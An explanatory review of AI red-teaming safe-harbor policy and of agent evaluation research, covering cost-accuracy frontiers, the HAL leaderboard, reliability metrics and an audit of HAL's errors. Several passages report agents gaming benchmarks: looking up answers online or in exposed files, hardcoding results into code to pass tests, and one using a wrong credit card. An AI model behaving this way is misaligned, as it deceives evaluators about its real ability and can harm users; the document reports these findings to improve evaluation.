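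Perlmutter did not think the research was improper and found that it probably did not infringe copyright. NTIA, which published the 2024 report on open models, had supported an exemption and believed the researchers who described a "chilling effect". In *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the Librarian of Congress called section 1201 "ill-suited" to such questions and urged Congress to take them up.

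The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that the decision helps researchers somewhat, because those threatened by a company under section 1201 can now cite the office's reasoning in reply. But that reasoning does not protect them from claims under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or from having their accounts closed. If Perlmutter was right about what obstructs researchers, the technical safe harbor matters more than the legal one.

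The campaign got further in New Jersey, though with less at stake. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly Resolution No. 158* (2024), introduced that September, mainly urges AI companies to protect employees who raise concerns about risk. The introduced version also calls for a "legal and technical safe harbor" for good-faith testing. It doesn't cite the paper, but it clearly draws on it. Its sentence on how "terms of service and enforcement strategies" discourage good-faith safety evaluations closely follows the paper's abstract. The resolution also directs the clerk to send copies to seven companies, the same seven whose policies the paper compared.

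A committee amended the resolution in October, and the Assembly passed it 74–0 on January 30, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *AR 158*. The resolution only urges companies to act, so it has no legal force. A Senate version went to the Labor Committee in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

### What companies changed

OpenAI made the clearest change before the paper was published. In late January 2024, it widened its safe harbor to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues write that OpenAI did this in response to an early draft of their proposal, though the evidence for this is their own account. They also found it unclear which activities the new wording protected.

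*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief that Kapoor co-wrote, found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

HackerOne runs programs through which outside hackers report flaws to its clients. On January 20, 2026, it launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Clients that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. These commitments cover only AI systems that the clients own or control.

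HackerOne's client guide, *Safe Harbor*, lists the Federation of American Scientists memo among the recommendations behind the new policy. It also shares the 2024 paper's position that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. The guide shows that HackerOne used the memo, but the company also had its own reasons to act. It had run a safe harbor for security research since 2022, had taken part in the copyright proceeding, and had pressed the Justice Department to clarify how the department's 2022 policy applied to AI.

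HackerOne's version also covers only half of the proposal, because the announced commitments don't include keeping a researcher's account open or restoring one that a company has closed. The policy is optional, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research is the default for new programs. HackerOne names Anthropic among its customers, but a customer has to adopt the AI safe harbor separately.

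The large AI companies have mostly preferred to control outside testing themselves. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions work from them, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing.

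Testers whom a company invites may see a model before release, and an evaluator working inside the company could examine parts of it that customers cannot reach. But the company chooses these testers and may decide what they study. A safe harbor protects people the company would never have invited. Midjourney, for example, would probably not have invited Southen. Such outsiders can usually test only released products, so they cannot replace testing before release.

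### From protecting researchers to handling their reports

Even a researcher with full legal protection may need to report a flaw to more than one company. A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on competing companies' models, and a flaw in a foundation model can carry over into dozens of products other firms have built on it.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) introduced a wider proposal, the 34-author paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It keeps the demand for researcher protections and adds a system for reporting flaws and coordinating the response. Researchers would submit standardized reports, developers would change their policies to protect those researchers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center would help get the reports to everyone affected. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Myers reports that a pilot of the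 center was being discussed with partners and quotes Longpre's warning that the plan "can't just be a framework on paper".

Part of it has since been implemented in FLARE-AI, a free, open-source system through which anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Users fill in one report, which the system is meant to send to every organization that needs it. Developers still have to agree to receive these reports and then act on them. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that researchers often did not know what to report or where, and that recipients rarely passed reports on. People who wanted to warn several companies had to fill in several different forms.

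At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Wider use would save researchers a lot of paperwork, but it would not by itself make reporting safer, because a researcher who sends ten companies a detailed account of a jailbreak also tells them that she may have broken their terms of service.

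## Counting cost and reliability when testing AI agents

Researchers who have access to a model still need a test that gives a meaningful score. Such a test is hard to design for AI agents, which can be expensive to run and may behave differently each time. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, which Anthropic describes as the system that turns a model into an agent by handling inputs, directing its use of tools and returning results.

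Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) report accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes. Developers can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts at each task. A model that solves a problem on 70% of independent attempts will solve it 91% of the time with two attempts, provided there is a way to check which attempt worked. Programming problems often come with example tests that can be used for this check. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million.

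### Elaborate agents against simple retries

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined in *AI Agents That Matter* whether the leading coding agents of the time owed their scores to clever design. They ran each agent five times on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When code failed the example tests, the LDB agent debugged it, the LATS agent explored alternative solutions, and the Reflexion agent analyzed what had gone wrong before trying again.

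Kapoor and his coauthors compared these agents with three baselines without that machinery. "Retry" gave the model the same problem up to five times. "Warming" did the same but gradually raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. "Escalation" started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failure.

| Agent | Mean accuracy | Mean cost of all 164 problems |
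|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB and the warming baseline had nearly the same accuracy, but LDB cost about 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. The developers of these agents had not tested them against such simple baselines, so nobody could tell whether debugging and reflection had raised the scores or the extra attempts had. GPT-4 alone already solved nine problems in ten, which left little room for a better design to improve the score, and Kapoor and his co-authors acknowledged that elaborate methods might help on harder problems.

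They also found agents that were, in effect, tailored to the test. An agent called STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, with a score of 35.8%. Its developers had written in procedures for the benchmark's own tasks, such as adding a particular ending to a web address to reach a user's profile. A redesign of the site could break such a procedure. Benchmark developers can prevent this by holding back some tasks, but for seven of the 17 benchmarks in the study, they had held back none and gave no sign of planning to.

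### The cost-accuracy frontier

Kapoor and his co-authors wanted evaluators to plot accuracy against cost. Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks at $1 each and agent B completes 90% at $5 each. A company could send a random quarter of its tasks to A and the rest to B. It would complete 87.5% of them (0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 90) at an average cost of $4 per task (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5).

Suppose agent C completes 84% of tasks at $4 each. C is more accurate than A and cheaper than B, but the mix of A and B completes more tasks for the same money. On a graph of accuracy against cost, every mix of A and B lies on the straight line between them, and C falls below that line. The cost-accuracy frontier consists of the agents and mixes that no other option beats.

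Developers can also tune an agent for cost and accuracy together. Kapoor and his colleagues did this with an agent that searches Wikipedia for the articles needed to answer a question, looking for settings and examples that kept its prompts short. This cut its running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3, at similar accuracy.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach on a much larger scale. Its 31 authors tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They built shared software, HAL, to run the tests and record every step. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

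The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a very cheap model, was on the frontier for seven, but a model can be there without performing well. On the airline benchmark, it was on the frontier with a score of 28% at a total cost of $0.31, while the leader scored 56% for $11.36, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard.

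A higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy or left it unchanged in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract overstates this as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The 21 comparisons include cases with no change.

Kapoor and his co-authors also used a language-model tool to search the agents' logs, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on a web research benchmark, agents had found the answers online, either in a copy of the dataset or in a paper. Other agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. In flight-booking tasks, some used the wrong credit card. Accuracy scores do not capture such differences, since a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details. The team also found in the logs that a scaffold supplied with the airline benchmark had test problems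 among its worked examples, so they dropped the scaffold's results.

HAL's scores depended heavily on the scaffold. In late 2025 the team published a result for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Kapoor recounted in a December post, collected in Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, that Nicholas Carlini then told the team about an updated scaffold that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With that scaffold the model scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual grading, and the team declared the benchmark solved, according to Princeton University's *HAL* home page. The best score listed there for the older scaffold is 51.1%, with Claude Opus 4.1.

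The same problem affects current models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reported both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. Both scores are informative, but someone comparing Astra with a competitor needs to know which setup each model used.

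### Changing prices and dangerous abilities

Cost figures go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. If agent B's cost also fell by 80%, from $5 to $1, B would cost the same as agent A and complete more tasks, so nobody would have a reason to choose A.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues recommended publishing the number of tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) along with the dollar cost, so that anyone could recalculate the cost later. HAL's site lets readers enter new token prices. Recalculating accounts for price cuts but not for differences in how people use a system. For example, the NovelQA benchmark gives a model all its questions about a novel at once. On that test, retrieving only the relevant passages costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. When users ask their questions one at a time, as they normally would, retrieval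 costs less than a twentieth as much.

Cost may also seem irrelevant in tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because these tests measure what a system can do at its best. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. They want evaluations for people choosing a product to include dollar costs, but they think it makes sense for scientific comparisons of models to control instead for something more stable, such as the computing power used in training.

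However, testing a system "at its best" has no natural limit if accuracy keeps rising with more attempts, as AlphaCode's did. An evaluator who stops after ten attempts could miss an ability that appears after a thousand. The cost also affects who can use the ability, since far more people can afford an attack that takes $100 of computing than one that takes $1 million. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities should therefore spend generously and report what they spent.

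### Measuring reliability

Two agents with the same accuracy and cost can still differ in how far anyone can depend on them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency (four metrics) is how far an agent repeats its outcomes, its steps and its use of resources when it does the same task again.
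- Robustness (three) is how well it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability (three) is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety (two) covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

To measure outcome consistency, for example, the researchers run an agent on each task five times, take the share of successes, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The researchers average these scores over all tasks.

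Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 60% on ten tasks. One always completes the same six tasks and fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task three times out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. A company could give the first agent the six tasks it completes and leave the rest to staff, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline benchmark and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most agents handled technical faults well, but many still had trouble when the researchers reworded a request. Such slow progress would support the view of AI as normal technology, since organizations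 have reason to delay adopting agents they cannot depend on.

In the latest results from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

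Whether the gains are "small" depends partly on the scale. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, and moving from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score. The scores differ so little partly because a weak agent can also be consistent. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the best score of 0.87, because it fails most tasks every time. The newest models in the results are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it is too early to say whether the pattern holds for the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

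The consistency formula in the preprint wrongly gave a score of zero to any task without a unanimous result. Four readers noticed the error, and the researchers corrected it. The researchers also found that their GAIA setup had exposed the answers. Each task's answer was in a file the agent could open, and many agents went directly to online copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both before publishing the final version.

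### The November 2026 audit

Liu (2026), of Shandong University, did a much more thorough check of HAL in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*. Liu recalculated parts of the leaderboard from its published logs, without running any agents, and found serious errors in the scores, costs and logs.

The scoring error concerned TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL had tested nine models with both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and its own Generalist scaffold. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower, which suggested that general-purpose agents perform much worse than specialized ones on specialized work.

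The grader often did not run. It starts only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent one last message and quit. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the signal, and HAL stored the ungraded conversation as a failure. The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

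Liu graded the missing conversations by replaying the agents' recorded actions. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, level with Tool-Calling overall, although it still trailed with seven of the nine models. Most of the improvement came from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark passes an agent on these if the database ends up unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. This lenient rule applies equally to both scaffolds. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist improved only from 28% to 33%. Those gains were real, since the logs show that the agents had made the required changes.

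HAL's costs were wrong for a different reason. When a request passed through one piece of software to another, the logging tool could record it at both levels, and HAL added the two charges together. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, and correct in 46. For example, HAL listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99.

If HAL had doubled every cost, the agents would have kept their relative positions, but doubling only some costs can change which agents are worth using. For example, if HAL counted agent C's cost twice, its true cost is $2 instead of $4. Sending three quarters of the tasks to A and one quarter to B also costs $2, and completes 82.5% of them. C completes 84%, so it belongs on the frontier.

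Larger differences in cost remain after the correction. On one web browsing benchmark, HAL lists a run with Claude Sonnet 4 at $1,577 and a slightly more accurate run with GPT-5 at $171. Even if HAL had double-counted only the Claude run, that run would still have cost more than four times as much as the GPT-5 run.

The logs also mixed the grader's actions with the agents'. To check an answer, the grader carries out the correct steps itself, and the software had saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed a complete, correct solution. Researchers who studied these records or trained agents on them would have relied partly on the grader's steps.

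Liu reported the problems on September 3, 2026, and HAL's maintainers replied on October 7 that they had reproduced all three. They had already added warnings to the site, including one that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound. As of November 3, they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived data. Liu's first report had mistakenly counted 73 graded conversations as ungraded.

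The audit doesn't undermine the case for measuring cost, but it weakens confidence in comparisons that depend on small differences in HAL's figures. Liu thinks such errors are common, since other leaderboards combine software in similar ways, and found a worse one in τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. A re-grading command there misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. Liu suggests simple safeguards, such as printing next to each accuracy figure the share of conversations that the grader scored.

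### Who else counts cost and reliability

Liu's audit is the clearest outside use of HAL. Liu credits Kapoor and his co-authors with the argument for reporting cost, and could not have done the audit without the logs they released.

Many other testers now report similar measures, but they had their own reasons. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists cost, response time and token use alongside scores, which customers would want to know anyway. ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, came out in November 2026. Rubio-Licht's *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (2026) lists the OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face and UC Berkeley among its makers. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports that they tested 12 models over 53,100 runs and found large differences in cost, inconsistent results, and safety failures in 15.7% of attempts. The Princeton group recommends a very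 similar combination of measures, but the similarity alone does not establish that ShellBench's makers got it from there.

Interest in reliability also has more than one origin. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 study for Google DeepMind, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on simple questions. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed repeatedly on closely related versions of a question. This supports the Princeton finding that good average scores can hide inconsistency. But in 2024, two years before the Princeton reliability paper, TAU-bench's developers had proposed counting a task as passed only if every attempt succeeds.

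Demands for better records are also spreading. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard should be published without an audit trail, and notes that OpenAI retired its coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after releasing it. Practice lags behind these demands. Liu cites a 2026 study of 50 software repositories for agent research, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

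Governments have heard the argument, but it is harder to show that they have acted on it. Researchers at Princeton University commented on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, recommending their reliability framework and warning that benchmarks focus almost entirely on accuracy. HAL's home page thanks four people at the UK's AI Security Institute, one of whom, J. J. Allaire, later wrote a paper with Kapoor and others on why evaluators should read agents' logs. Working with someone at the institute is a closer tie to government than submitting a comment, but it is not evidence that the institute has changed how it tests AI.
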